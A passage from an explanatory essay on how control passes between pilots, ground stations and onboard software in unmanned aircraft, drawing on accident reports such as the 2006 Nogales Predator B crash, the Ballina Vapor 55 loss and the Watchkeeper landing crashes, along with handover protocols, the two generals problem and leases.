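For just over two minutes, the pilot had a working link, a working console and a warning that named the fault. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to Customs and Border Protection explains how he could miss the warning. The camera console did not normally show engine data on its main display, because camera operators did not need it. The engine warning appeared on a lower screen, among several others that were not ranked by importance. Every fault set off the same tone. The technician heard it and thought it meant they had lost the satellite link, a backup to the main radio.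 They had lost that link too, because the aircraft switched off its satellite equipment to save battery power when the engine stopped.

The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had locked up too. Telemetry later showed that it hadn't, but its main display was probably blank by then, and the system gave no message to identify a lock-up. On a console showing so little, an aircraft descending with its engine off looks much like one that is not responding to commands.

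The pilot said he decided to cut the link, while the technician remembered telling him to do it. The technician switched off the ground data terminal, the radio equipment that connected the station to the aircraft. This was meant to start the aircraft's lost-link routine, a stored route that it flies by itself. The pilot expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet, but without engine power it could only glide down. Even with power, it would not have climbed to that height first, because the pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet.

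When the technician cut the radio, control passed a second time, from a person to software. This made the situation worse, because the pilot could have reopened the fuel valve with the lever beside him, and the onboard software had no command for doing so. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

The pilot had telephoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. The instructor arrived shortly after the terminal went off, looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was too low for a direct radio path, and attempts to reach it from the station and from a smaller mobile station failed. It hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house at about 3:50, some 17 minutes after the engine stopped, but nobody was hurt.

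At the moment of the switch, the camera console held control, the pilot knew it, and the aircraft carried out the console's commands, so there was no authority gap. The divergence was over the position of a lever, which the people in the room still took to be a camera setting, while the software read it as a command to stop the engine.

### What air traffic controllers knew

Controllers in Albuquerque were responsible for keeping other aircraft away from the Predator, which was cleared to fly at 15,000 feet inside a protected block of airspace. They tracked it by its transponder, which answers radar with an identity code and altitude. When the engine stopped, the aircraft cut power to both the transponder and the satellite link.

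The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration puts the loss of the transponder at about 3:33, followed by six minutes of intermittent radar echoes without altitude data. According to the NTSB brief, the controller lost the transponder signal at 3:39:45 and immediately asked the pilot to reset it. If the earlier time is right, the controllers had no altitude data for several minutes before anyone mentioned it to the pilot. They blocked the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground, and a minute later the pilot told them that the link was down.

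In the lost links the controllers had seen before, the aircraft had flown home through a corridor north of Nogales, so they expected it to do so again. But Customs and Border Protection routinely changed the lost-link route, and had changed it for this flight without telling the controllers. The new route did not return to the airfield. The approval for the flight required the pilot to tell controllers the lost-link route, the last known position, the remaining fuel and several other details. The pilot did not volunteer the route, and the controller did not ask for it.

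The controller considered the situation an emergency, but he had never declared one in his career and left the decision to his supervisor. The supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news that the aircraft had landed, then did not know what to do. The controllers responsible for the airspace did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours. The facility's manager later said he had not thought the crash counted as an aircraft accident, because nobody had boarded the aircraft.

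So the confusion spread beyond the ground control station. The controllers assumed the route of earlier flights, the official approval listed a different one, and the aircraft had a third stored in its memory. Even if the controllers had been right about the route, they would have been wrong about the height, because they could not know that the engine was dead.

### The official cause and the recommendations

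The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives a probable cause with two parts. The pilot failed to use the checklist when switching consoles, which led to the closed fuel valve and the loss of power. There was also no flight instructor in the station, although Customs and Border Protection had approved this pilot only on the condition that one be present. The document lists repeated and unresolved lock-ups, inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer, and inadequate oversight by the operator as contributing factors.

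Of the 22 recommendations, 17 went to Customs and Border Protection and five to the Federal Aviation Administration. The NTSB asked for design changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, rank warnings by urgency, keep the transponder working after an engine stops, and let the pilot restart the engine without a direct radio path. It wanted the causes of the lock-ups found and corrected, a proper maintenance programme, better emergency training, and a backup pilot or equivalent available during flights. It also called for safer lost-link routes, training on how the aircraft behaves on them, and a safety plan for the life of the programme.

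Both agencies were advised to have pilots and controllers meet regularly in person to agree on who does what when a flight goes wrong. They were also asked to have crews' conversations recorded, because investigators had no recording of the telephone calls or the conversations in the station. The Federal Aviation Administration was asked to apply the emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to unmanned ones, and to collect and study operators' reports of safety incidents.

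One proposed change would have directly prevented the accident by blocking a transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles are in different positions. The NTSB knew of the proposal but could not judge it, because Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not yet released the design details. The block would also have to work when one console has frozen, since that is when crews need to switch and when its lever readings may be out of date.

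### An omitted check or a badly designed lever

Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the crash in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts errors into unsafe acts, the conditions that prompted them, poor supervision and organisational influences. They describe the unmatched levers as a case of mode confusion and treat the pilot's error as the likely product of faulty design and management. They argue that the NTSB concentrates on the immediate causes and on the people at the controls.

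That is a fair description of the probable-cause statement, which lists the pilot's omission first. Mark Rosenker, the NTSB's chairman, took the same view of the job, saying in Werfelman's article that "the pilot is still the pilot" at a remote console. The description fits the NTSB's letters to Customs and Border Protection less well. Carrigan and colleagues say the NTSB's report did not directly identify the need for reliability analysis or the organisations' complacency. Yet the NTSB told Customs and Border Protection that giving one lever two functions could cause an unsafe condition, that the agency had not required a comprehensive safety assessment from the manufacturer, and that both organisations had come to accept lock-ups as routine.

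Much of the disagreement is therefore about which fact to emphasize. The two accounts can still be tested against the case because they explain different parts of it.

The engine stopped at 3:33 that morning because the pilot switched consoles without matching the levers. The lever had presumably worked the same way on the aircraft's 117 earlier flights. A log recorded 16 console lock-ups since December 2005, so a lock-up did not by itself bring an aircraft down.

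There is strong evidence that latent causes help explain why he left out that step. He had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the older Predator A, whose consoles have no condition lever to match, so any habit of switching consoles he brought from the older aircraft would have lacked the step he missed. His training form showed five uncompleted events, two of which were handover procedures on the ground and in the air. The manufacturer nevertheless asked for him to be approved, and a Customs and Border Protection representative, who was still in training himself, gave the approval verbally. The NTSB recorded all this, but none of its 22 recommendations deals directly with who may approve a pilot. Carrigan and colleagues go further than the official response by identifying the unclear relationship between the approving bodies as a cause.

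The lever's design also explains why the error had happened before. In July 2004, the engine of a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard shut down after its crew switched operating positions, but the crew restarted it. Two such shutdowns under different operators suggest that the console was more to blame than one man's haste, though nobody has published how many switches crews completed safely. The Coast Guard crew's recovery also shows that the Predator B could still have been saved after the levers were mismatched, if its crew had recognised that the engine had stopped. The poor warnings matter more than the checklist in explaining why they didn't.

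An analyst who looks for latent causes will usually find some, because the classification has a place for errors at every level, but it doesn't measure how much each one mattered. The shortage of spare parts, for instance, belongs in a review of the programme but is only remotely linked to the closed fuel valve. Carrigan and colleagues also suggest that a higher lost-link altitude might have slowed the descent and left more time to restore contact. A higher setting might have made the glide shallower, but the aircraft had no power and could not have stayed in the air.

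Carrigan and colleagues recommend a warning and a lockout when someone tries to transfer control with unmatched levers, much like the change already proposed to the NTSB. They prefer this to relying on more training, because designers should expect operators to make mistakes.

On 5 December 2012, an MQ-9 crashed in Nevada after a handover to a station that technicians had just converted from another model of aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the technicians had set up the pilot's throttle wrongly, so that any position except fully forward could command reverse thrust. Another pilot ran the station's checks hours before the flight but did not complete the checklist that would have exposed the fault. The pilot who took over the aircraft then skipped the same checklist.

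For 59 minutes the throttle's faulty command had no effect, because the autopilot was holding altitude and its software overrode the command. When the pilot switched off altitude hold and eased the throttle back, the engine went into reverse and the nose dropped. When he switched altitude hold on again, the aircraft flew normally. He never worked out the connection, and the aircraft stalled and crashed about 12 minutes after the first episode. The mismatch at Nogales took effect within a second of the handover, but the one in Nevada was far harder to trace back to the handover because it stayed hidden for about an hour and then appeared only when altitude hold was off.

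A checklist can also cause harm by distracting the pilot. In June 2016, a pilot with 767 hours on the MQ-9 took control of one and mistook its climb to a preprogrammed height for a malfunction. He switched to the landing configuration to fly by hand, which also turned off the stall protection. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash*, he was preoccupied with the handover checklist when the aircraft stalled, and he missed the warnings. The U.S. Air Force investigation listed his decision to prioritize the checklist as one of the causes. The problem was his understanding of what the aircraft was about to do when he received it, not the levers, so a handover has to pass on the plan as well as the controls.

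### The wrong lever at Syracuse

In June 2020, an MQ-9 crashed shortly after take-off from the airport at Syracuse, New York. Air Force investigators concluded that the pilot had meant to move the flap lever but moved the condition lever next to it, which cut off the fuel. The aircraft was too low to recover.

At Syracuse, one pilot was flying from one console, and it was clear who held control. The lever worked as it always did in that position. The error was a slip of the hand, whereas the Nogales pilot failed to move a lever. Neither a block on mismatched transfers nor a perfect handover procedure would have prevented the Syracuse error.

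In both accidents, an ordinary movement or resting position of the fuel lever, one lever among several, was enough to stop the aircraft's only engine in flight. This counts against treating Nogales purely as a handover accident. The handover turned a camera setting into an engine command, but the consequences were so severe because the console let a single lever position shut off the fuel without a further check.

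### How standards represent who holds control

STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard intended to let one country's ground stations work with another's unmanned aircraft. It divides control into five levels. At level 1, a station receives the aircraft's sensor data through another system, and at level 2 it receives the data directly. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 adds control of the aircraft in flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. A station requests a level for a particular aircraft and receives a reply showing what was granted.

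The levels give precise terms for what a handover transfers. The agent's console at Nogales had roughly level 3, and the switch raised it to the level of a pilot's console. A crew that says only "you have control" doesn't specify whether control of the camera transfers along with control of the aircraft.

MAVLink's basic method for handing over control is an exchange of requests and replies. The protocol's documentation also describes a newer set of messages, in which the aircraft continually reports the identity number of the station in control. Every station that receives this report can display which station has control, instead of relying on its own record of the last request it sent.

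The newer messages also cover the case in which the current holder has to give permission. The aircraft at first refuses the request and forwards it to the station in control. The operator there can release the aircraft or allow the other station to take over, and this permission expires after a short time rather than lasting for the rest of the flight. If the operator does neither, the current station keeps control. Once control has changed, the aircraft should reject commands from stations without permission.

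These messages cover the request, the release, the confirmation and the display. They do not compare the position of Tomas's throttle with Ines's, and they cannot show whether he knows about the climb that the autopilot will begin in a minute. At Nogales, a status report of this kind would have correctly identified the camera console as the one in control from 3:32:57 onwards.

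## Loss of the radio link and the aircraft's own decisions

When the radio link to an unmanned aircraft fails, control passes to its software without anyone requesting or accepting the change. The Nogales crew cut their link on purpose, but usually nobody chooses when the link fails. The people who set up the flight have already planned what the aircraft will do next, and those watching it may not know that it has begun following that plan.

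### How software decides that the link has gone

Each end of a radio link can detect a failure only by registering that messages have stopped arriving, and a short silence may not mean the link has failed. Interference and changes in how radio waves travel can interrupt a link, according to a document from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The software therefore runs a timer that restarts with each message, and it treats the link as lost when the timer passes a set limit. If the limit is too short, the aircraft abandons its task at every brief interruption, and its supervisor must notice the mode change each time. If the limit is too long, the aircraft may fly a long way with nobody able to stop it.

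The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has standard terms that distinguish a temporary interruption of the link from a lost link. They appear in *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which applies from 26 November 2026. If the link stays too poor for longer than the "decision time" for the pilot to manage the flight safely, the system declares it lost. Excessive delay or corrupted data can make a link too poor, as can silence, so a link can be lost by this definition while messages are still arriving.

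If any message restarts the lost-link timer, an aircraft may not detect that its ground station can no longer control it. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Tekever AR5 Evolution MK 2.3, G-TEKG* (2025) describes one such incident. On 14 February 2025, a twin-engined Tekever AR5 drone was flying from Lydd Airport in Kent when its ground control unit lost power. The aircraft could return to base by itself after losing its link, but it didn't, because it was still receiving the link's heartbeat from a station whose control systems had stopped working. It flew a holding pattern, as its settings required, and would have continued until someone switched off the heartbeat or restored communications.

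The crew had less than six minutes of backup power when they declared an urgent situation to air traffic control. They borrowed a backup unit from a neighbouring control unit, lost time because the plugs had no labels, and regained limited control 18 minutes after the trouble began. Unplugging a laptop had probably tripped a circuit breaker, and resetting it would have been enough to restore power. The operator has since improved the backup power, labels, wiring diagrams and procedures, but the AAIB lists no change to the heartbeat.

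*When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of attacks on drones controlled over 5G networks, describes how an aircraft may still answer a ping (a simple connection test) when it is no longer doing what its operator intends.

### Hold, continue, return, land or end the flight

Holding keeps the aircraft near where its supervisor last saw it and gives the link time to recover. In January 2023, an antenna fault cut the link to another Tekever AR5 over the English Channel for several minutes. According to the AAIB, the aircraft held until the link came back, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. But holding also keeps the aircraft where the link failed. The survey *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) gives the example of a drone that loses its link behind a tall building and hovers there until its battery runs out.

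Continuing along the route would carry that drone out from behind the building. It also keeps the aircraft predictable for anyone who knows the route, but takes it further away if the link stays down. Returning home requires a correct home position and a safe height for the whole flight. Landing at once avoids the flight home, but the software may have no way to check what is underneath.

Ending the flight means deliberately bringing the aircraft down, even though this may destroy it. A test flight over Salisbury Plain ended this way in December 2025, after trouble that the AAIB traced to the drone's navigation module. The drone was brought down only after confirmation that it was over a safe area. Software that ends a flight after losing its radio link has to rely on a stored map to confirm this.

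### Losing one direction or both

Commands and reports can fail separately, and each end knows only what it receives.

| What fails | The aircraft | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | Receives nothing, so its timer runs out and its routine starts | Sees live reports and takes herself to be in control until a command has no effect or the reported mode changes |
| Reports only | Receives commands normally and stays in its current mode | Sees a frozen screen, takes the aircraft to be out of reach and expects the routine to start |
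| Both | Receives nothing, so its timer runs out and its routine starts | Sees a frozen screen and rightly expects the routine, but cannot see when it starts |

The supervisor's screen looks the same in the last two rows, although the aircraft behaves differently. If only the reports have failed during manual flight, the aircraft still follows the sticks. A supervisor who thinks the link is dead might put the controller down on its side, or hand it to a colleague, and steer the aircraft without knowing it. She can make the aircraft behave as she expects by switching off her transmitter, so that the aircraft's timer runs out too, but she then loses a working command path.

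If the aircraft stops receiving commands but can still transmit, it can report how long ago it last received one. This helps only if the pilot's display is accurate. The AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) describes a helicopter drone on a training flight in Wales in March 2025. After a brief radio fault, its autopilot switched from the planned route to loitering, while the pilot's control unit showed "rtl", for return to launch. The drone later fell and burned, probably because of interference from a newly fitted transponder, and the AAIB does not blame the display.

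In tests after the crash, the manufacturer disconnected the drone's radio modem and found that the system held the last value of every control channel until the connection returned. Software that reads only those values cannot distinguish a lost radio link from a pilot holding the stick still.

### A forty-second outage

In a hypothetical example, a drone is flying a stored route away from home at 12 metres a second while its supervisor watches. The radio link fails in both directions at 0 seconds. The supervisor's station sounds an alarm at 5 seconds, the drone turns for home at 30 seconds, and the link returns at 40 seconds.

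| Seconds | Who can act | Who thinks they can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Only the autopilot, which is following the route | The supervisor thinks she can intervene |
| 5 to 30 | Only the autopilot, and its rules do not yet let it turn back | The supervisor knows she cannot, but may think the aircraft is already flying home |
| 30 to 40 | Only the autopilot, which is now flying home | The supervisor knows she cannot, and has only a clock to tell her what the aircraft is doing |
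| After 40 | The supervisor, either at once or only after she cancels the return, depending on the design | The supervisor probably thinks she can act at once |

At 30 seconds, the drone is 360 metres beyond its frozen symbol on the map. If the link had come back at 29 seconds, the aircraft would have continued along its route, but the supervisor, after 24 seconds of alarm, might well have expected it to be flying home.

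Suppose a helicopter appears at 20 seconds and she presses a button to make the drone descend 50 metres. If the station sends the command only once, the command is lost and the drone will still be at its old height when the link returns. If the station repeats the command until the drone acknowledges it, the drone will descend at 40 seconds. By then it will be on a different track, the helicopter may have gone, and the ground below may be higher.

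An operator in Australia was wrong about which of these a station would do. On 24 October 2016, a Lockheed Martin Stalker, a fixed-wing drone with extra rotors for vertical take-off, climbed into a blind spot above its ground antenna and lost its link. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes what followed in *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017). Within seconds, the software correctly ordered the aircraft to return to the launch point and land. A second later, a coding error caused the software to issue another command, which left the aircraft hovering.

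After about five minutes, the operator selected "abort" and then noticed that the link was down. The operator expected the station to keep sending the command until the aircraft acknowledged it, but the station did not, and it did not allow a second "abort" once the link was back. Repeating the command would probably have made no difference, because the faulty command had also locked the operator out. The aircraft hovered for roughly another four minutes with a working link. Its wiring, designed for two minutes of vertical climb power, overheated and failed 11 minutes after launch, and the aircraft fell to the ground.

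A late command can still show what the pilot wanted. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, studied a drone on a possible collision course with a round-trip communication delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. Their software calculates in advance how long the drone can safely wait for its pilot, given the other aircraft's relative position and motion. If a command arrives within that time, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre of the kind the pilot chose. In 10,000 simulated encounters, it used pilots' commands 15.81 percent more than the avoidance system did alone, and caused no near mid-air collisions. The simulated intruder moved according to fixed probabilities, so the reliability of the safe waiting times depends on how well those probabilities match real traffic.

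### The two generals problem

Many of these mismatches would disappear if the aircraft and the station could be certain that they changed control at the same moment. A well-known result in computer science shows that no number of acknowledgements can provide this certainty. Jim Gray described the problem in 1978, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analysed what each side can know.

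Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have not yet agreed on a plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other knows. A guaranteed joint attack requires every level, which Halpern and Moses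 call common knowledge, so the generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose the generals are guaranteed to attack together once a tenth and final message is delivered. Whoever sends that message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost, so nine messages are enough. The same argument applies to the ninth message, the eighth and all the others, so the generals would attack together without exchanging any messages. That is impossible, because B would never have heard of the plan.

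If Ines has to stop flying at the exact moment Tomas starts, and they can communicate only over an unreliable link, one of them must act without knowing whether their last message arrived. If the aircraft decides which station it obeys, it is always definite who holds authority. But the aircraft reports its decision over the same link, so a station can still be wrong about who does.

The proof rules out certainty, but an exchange can still be very reliable. If each message has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, three copies will all fail only once in a million times. But real outages tend to last longer than the gap between copies, so one outage can block all three. Halpern and Moses also show that weaker kinds of coordination, such as acting within a set time of each other, are possible in some practical systems.

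### Permission that expires

During a handover, the two stations must never both steer, but a short gap in which neither does is usually acceptable if the autopilot can keep the aircraft steady. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way to get this kind of guarantee for shared computer files. A server gives a workstation rights over a file for a fixed time, perhaps 10 seconds, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits until the time is up and then carries on. Neither has to send a final message, because both already have the expiry time.

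An aircraft could lend control to a station in the same way. It might give Ines's station 10 seconds of manual control at a time and renew the permission every few seconds. If the renewals stop arriving, her station disables the stick when her time runs out. The aircraft waits the full 10 seconds on its own clock before it accepts Tomas or starts its lost-link routine. If a renewal doesn't reach her station, the aircraft waits longer than it needs to, but Ines and Tomas never both have control.

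This works only if her permission ends first on her own station's clock. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the holder's time by the message delay and by an allowance for clock error. If the message takes 0.5 seconds and the allowance is 0.2, then:

Time the station may use = 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 9.3 seconds

The station starts counting when the message arrives, at 0.5 seconds, and stops at 9.8, just before the aircraft's 10-second limit. If the station's clock runs 10 percent slow, it takes 10.33 real seconds to count 9.3. Her station then keeps control until 10.83 seconds, an overlap of 0.83 seconds. If the clock runs 10 percent fast, her permission ends at about 8.95 seconds, leaving a gap of about a second. A fast aircraft clock is dangerous in the same way as a slow station clock, because the aircraft may give control to Tomas too early.

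Gray and Cheriton note that errors in the safe direction only create extra traffic between computers. For an aircraft, they create short periods when nobody on the ground can steer. The two clocks must run at nearly the same rate, but they do not have to show the same time. With these numbers, the allowance covers a station clock that is about 2 percent slow, and an ordinary quartz clock is far more accurate than that. A message that takes longer than 0.5 seconds is a more likely cause of overlap. The station can avoid this by counting from the moment it requested the renewal, which is always earlier than the moment the aircraft granted it.

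*Leases* describes the broader principle as drawing conclusions from the passage of time, even without communication. The supervisor in the forty-second outage can use it to conclude, shortly after 30 seconds, that the aircraft has turned for home, as long as it has stopped receiving her station's messages. Her station can ensure this by going silent when the alarm sounds. She also needs to know which home position the aircraft has stored.

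### The home position at Ballina

On 27 September 2016, a pilot was testing a Vapor 55, a 25-kilogram unmanned helicopter, at Lighthouse Beach in Ballina, New South Wales. According to the ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017), the pilot had flown it manually for about seven minutes when the data link failed at 124 feet. Thirty seconds later, the helicopter switched to "home" mode and began flying at 154 feet towards its stored home position, which was in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 kilometres to the north. The helicopter could fly for at most an hour. It did not respond to the pilot's controls, went out of sight and was never found.

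The error began when the pilot prepared a map of the flying area. The pilot had marked the area's north-western and south-eastern corners in Google Earth on another computer, then copied the picture to the ground control station. To tie the picture to real positions, the pilot had to enter the latitude and longitude of two points. The station's software set each new latitude to north by default and had no option to change this. The pilot entered the north-western point correctly but entered the south-eastern one with a northern latitude.

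The station now treated a picture of a beach as a map from about 29 degrees south to about 29 degrees north. The pilot set the home position and waypoints by dragging icons onto the picture, so an icon could be in the right place on the beach but have the wrong stored coordinates. If the software spaced latitudes evenly, the home icon was about a fifth of the way down from the upper marker to the lower one. Four of the waypoints ended up in the northern hemisphere.

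The pilot reported that both the pilot and an observer had checked the latitude, longitude and height of every waypoint. The ATSB does not explain how both missed the error. The latitude and longitude figures in the picture were only part of the image and did not show what the station had stored. A separate "flight plan" tab gave the distance and duration of the planned mission, which could have revealed the error, but the operator's pre-flight procedures did not include checking that tab. The manufacturer's procedure required the crew to verify the home position for lost communications, though the operator said the manual did not explain how.

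Nothing in the flight revealed the mistake either. The helicopter's starting position was correct because it came from its own satellite receiver, and in manual mode the helicopter never used the waypoints. The home position had no effect until the link failed. The ATSB points out that the helicopter would also have flown north if the pilot had pressed the "home" button with the link working.

The ATSB gives inconsistent figures for the delay and does not reconcile them. Its report and summary both state that the helicopter entered "home" mode 30 seconds after losing the signal. The report also states that the system waits 10 seconds in automatic mode and 2 seconds in manual mode, and that on this flight it began homing after 2 seconds. A shorter limit makes sense in manual mode, where the aircraft depends on the pilot's inputs. If 30 seconds is right, the helicopter spent most of that time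 in a mode that relied on inputs it could not receive.

In "home" mode, the software ignored the joystick unless the pilot first selected "manual" on the laptop. The manufacturer said the pilot should have used the "manual" or "hold" command. The pilot reported trying "hold" and getting no response, but the station's data contains no record of it. Neither command could have reached the helicopter while the link was down. Investigators could not establish why the signal failed.

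The operator added checks of the entered data and flight plans to its pre-launch checklists and agreed to look into fitting tracking devices. The manufacturer reviewed its training on coordinates and told its trainers about the incident. It kept the northern default, reasoning that changing it could interfere with proper pre-flight checks.

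## When the aircraft misjudges its own state

At Ballina, the helicopter stored an error that a person had typed. An aircraft's software can also arrive at a false value by itself, because no sensor directly measures some of the facts it acts on. For example, the software usually has to infer whether the aircraft has landed from height, motion and timing, and the answer changes almost everything it should do next. In the air, it keeps the engine running and uses the control surfaces to hold a path. After landing, it cuts the power and may use the same surfaces to press the wheels onto the runway.

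An aircraft's estimate of its own state can also change what a person's command does. The crew of the British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone that lands itself, can order it to abandon a landing. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), if the order arrives before the final approach, the aircraft carries on along its route. During the approach, the order makes it climb away for another attempt. Once the software has recorded that the aircraft is rolling along the ground, the aircraft continues with the landing despite the order. If that record is wrong, the aircraft could continue trying to land after the crew has correctly ordered it to climb away.

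### A landing rule and readings that satisfy it

Many wheeled aircraft have a switch on the landing gear that closes when the wheels take the aircraft's weight. A drone without one has to combine other evidence to detect a landing. Suppose a quadcopter records a landing and stops its motors when, for one second, its downward-facing rangefinder reads less than 0.5 metres, its vertical speed is below 0.2 metres a second, and its autopilot is commanding a descent. The speed condition prevents a shutdown as the drone drops past the edge of a roof, and the descent condition prevents one during a low hover. The one-second requirement filters out brief false readings.

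The drone is now coming down over a field with a patch of fog in it.

| Seconds | True height | Rangefinder | Vertical speed | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 m | 30.0 m | 1.0 m/s down | Continues the descent |
| 0.5 | 29.5 m | 0.4 m | 1.0 m/s down | Continues the descent |
| 1.0 | 29.0 m | 0.4 m | 0.1 m/s down | Starts the one-second timer |
| 2.0 | 28.9 m | 0.4 m | 0.1 m/s down | Records a landing and stops the motors |

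The drone hits the ground about 2.4 seconds later. Only the rangefinder was wrong, because its beam had bounced off the fog. The vertical speed was correct, since rising air was holding the drone almost level, and the autopilot was commanding a descent. Of the three pieces of evidence the rule uses, only the rangefinder reading concerns the distance to the ground. The other two can also be true of a drone in an updraught.

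A five-second timer would have prevented this crash if the updraught had lasted only three seconds. It would also keep the rotors turning for five seconds after every real landing, perhaps while someone walks over to collect the drone. Stricter conditions reduce false landing detections, but they make the software slower to detect real landings and more likely to miss them altogether.

### How Watchkeeper registers a touchdown

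Watchkeeper has a wingspan of nearly 11 metres and weighs up to 500 kilograms. Its crew sends commands from a ground control station but never moves a control surface directly. The onboard computer flies the aircraft from engine start to engine shutdown.

The drone's forerunner, the Hermes 450, and a Watchkeeper prototype both had a mechanical switch on the main landing gear. Some of the Hermes switches had failed, and the Army wanted to operate from rough strips, where damage was more likely. Thales UK, the prime contractor, therefore replaced the switch with a calculation. A separate switch on the nose wheel still kept the aircraft's high-powered laser and radar from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it to decide whether the aircraft had landed.

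The calculation has two stages. When the laser altimeters under the fuselage read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second, the software opens a time window in which it looks for the jolt of a touchdown. In a real landing, the main wheels hit first and push the aircraft upward, then the nose drops as the front wheel comes down. The software takes the extra vertical acceleration in metres per second squared, which is positive for an upward jolt. From this it subtracts the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. It ignores the difference in units and registers a touch if the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second:

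Acceleration − pitch rate > 7

If the wheels push the aircraft upward at 3 and the nose falls at 5 degrees a second, the result is 3 − (−5) = 8, which counts as a touch. But an aircraft that simply lowers its nose in flight can pass the same test. If the nose falls at 12 degrees a second, the condition becomes:

Acceleration + 12 > 7, so acceleration > −5

The aircraft can therefore be accelerating downward at almost 5 metres per second squared, the opposite of a touchdown jolt, and still satisfy the rule. The test is safe only if the first stage keeps the window closed until the aircraft is just above the runway.

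After a touch, the software checks whether the aircraft has bounced. If it has, the software waits for it to settle, which requires an upward acceleration of only about 1 metre per second squared for a tenth of a second. It then records the aircraft as on the ground and stops checking for bounces. Abandoning the landing for any reason resets the record to "in air". The software abandons a landing if the aircraft has not reached the rolling stage 2.8 seconds after the first low altimeter readings.

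### The October 2014 crash

On 16 October 2014, a Watchkeeper drone crashed at West Wales Airport. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* identifies the crew as civilians from UAV Tactical Systems, the joint venture that manufactures the drone in Britain. The flight was meant to train some crew members to operate the Watchkeeper and to keep others in practice. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the Military Aviation Authority's report, one of the data links dropped out four times during the flight and reconnected each time. Forecasters expected thunderstorms, so the crew planned to land after 90 minutes.

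The runway was wet, and the crew worried that reflections from it would cause the laser altimeters to give false readings. They knew the software would abandon the approach if it detected a height discrepancy. To prevent this, they selected an override for altimeter differences. They also selected "master override", which stops the software from abandoning a landing for any reason, so only the crew could then abandon it.

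Master override could also change the landing rule. If it was on and the software found a fault or a disagreement in the altimeters late in the approach, the software discarded both readings and opened the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1, to allow for errors in the satellite position. At the normal approach speed of about 55 knots, an aircraft on the planned path takes roughly 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres, compared with less than two seconds from 1 metre. This left much more time in which the software could mistake a gust for a touchdown.

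In 2014, according to the later Defence Safety Authority inquiry, the window for detecting a landing opened at 20 metres, and turbulence on the final approach satisfied the test while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The software recorded a landing and pushed the nose down, as it would to hold the front wheel on the runway, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

The landing system then indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They did not know anything was wrong until someone called "crash" on the control tower's frequency. When they heard the call and found that they had lost the data link, they tried to cut the engine, but this had no effect.

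At that point, the crew and the software agreed. An analyst who compared a model of the machine with a model of its user, as Rushby did for the MD-88, would have found no mode confusion. To find the error, the analyst would also have had to model the aircraft's true height and let it differ from the software's record.

### Three approaches to Boscombe Down

The second crash happened on 2 November 2015 at Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire. An Army crew took off in fog with visibility of 150 metres. The pilot and the payload operator, who works the sensors, were on their first flight since finishing their conversion course, and an experienced captain sat behind them. The ground radar that normally guides the landing was out of order, so the aircraft was due to land using its satellite position.

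Watchkeeper's landing sequence starts at a "connect point", which on this day was about 110 metres above the ground. There the computer switches on the laser altimeters and begins to use their readings. The drone's technical manual suggests the altimeters are effective from 1 to 30 metres, and their manufacturer gives a maximum of 80 metres over a white surface. At 110 metres they were unlikely to detect the ground, and a reading below 1 metre had to be wrong. But on all three approaches, cloud just beneath the aircraft produced such a reading, which opened the touchdown window.

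On the first approach, the software detected no jolt. The 2.8 seconds ran out, and the aircraft abandoned the landing. The crew repeated the command to land, expecting the aircraft to resume the approach, but it turned towards the start of the landing route. They then ordered an abort, which sent it round for another attempt. On the second approach, the software registered a touch and a bounce while the aircraft was still more than 300 feet up. The 2.8 seconds ran out again, and the automatic abort cleared the false record. Both times the crew saw the caution "Land Status Timeout".

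The crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorized the flight. The officer was in the ground control station but did not put on a headset, and the Defence Safety Authority (2016) found that this prevented a full discussion. The crew then selected master override, and four minutes later the aircraft reached the connect point for the third time.

| Time | Height | What the software did |
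|---|---|---|
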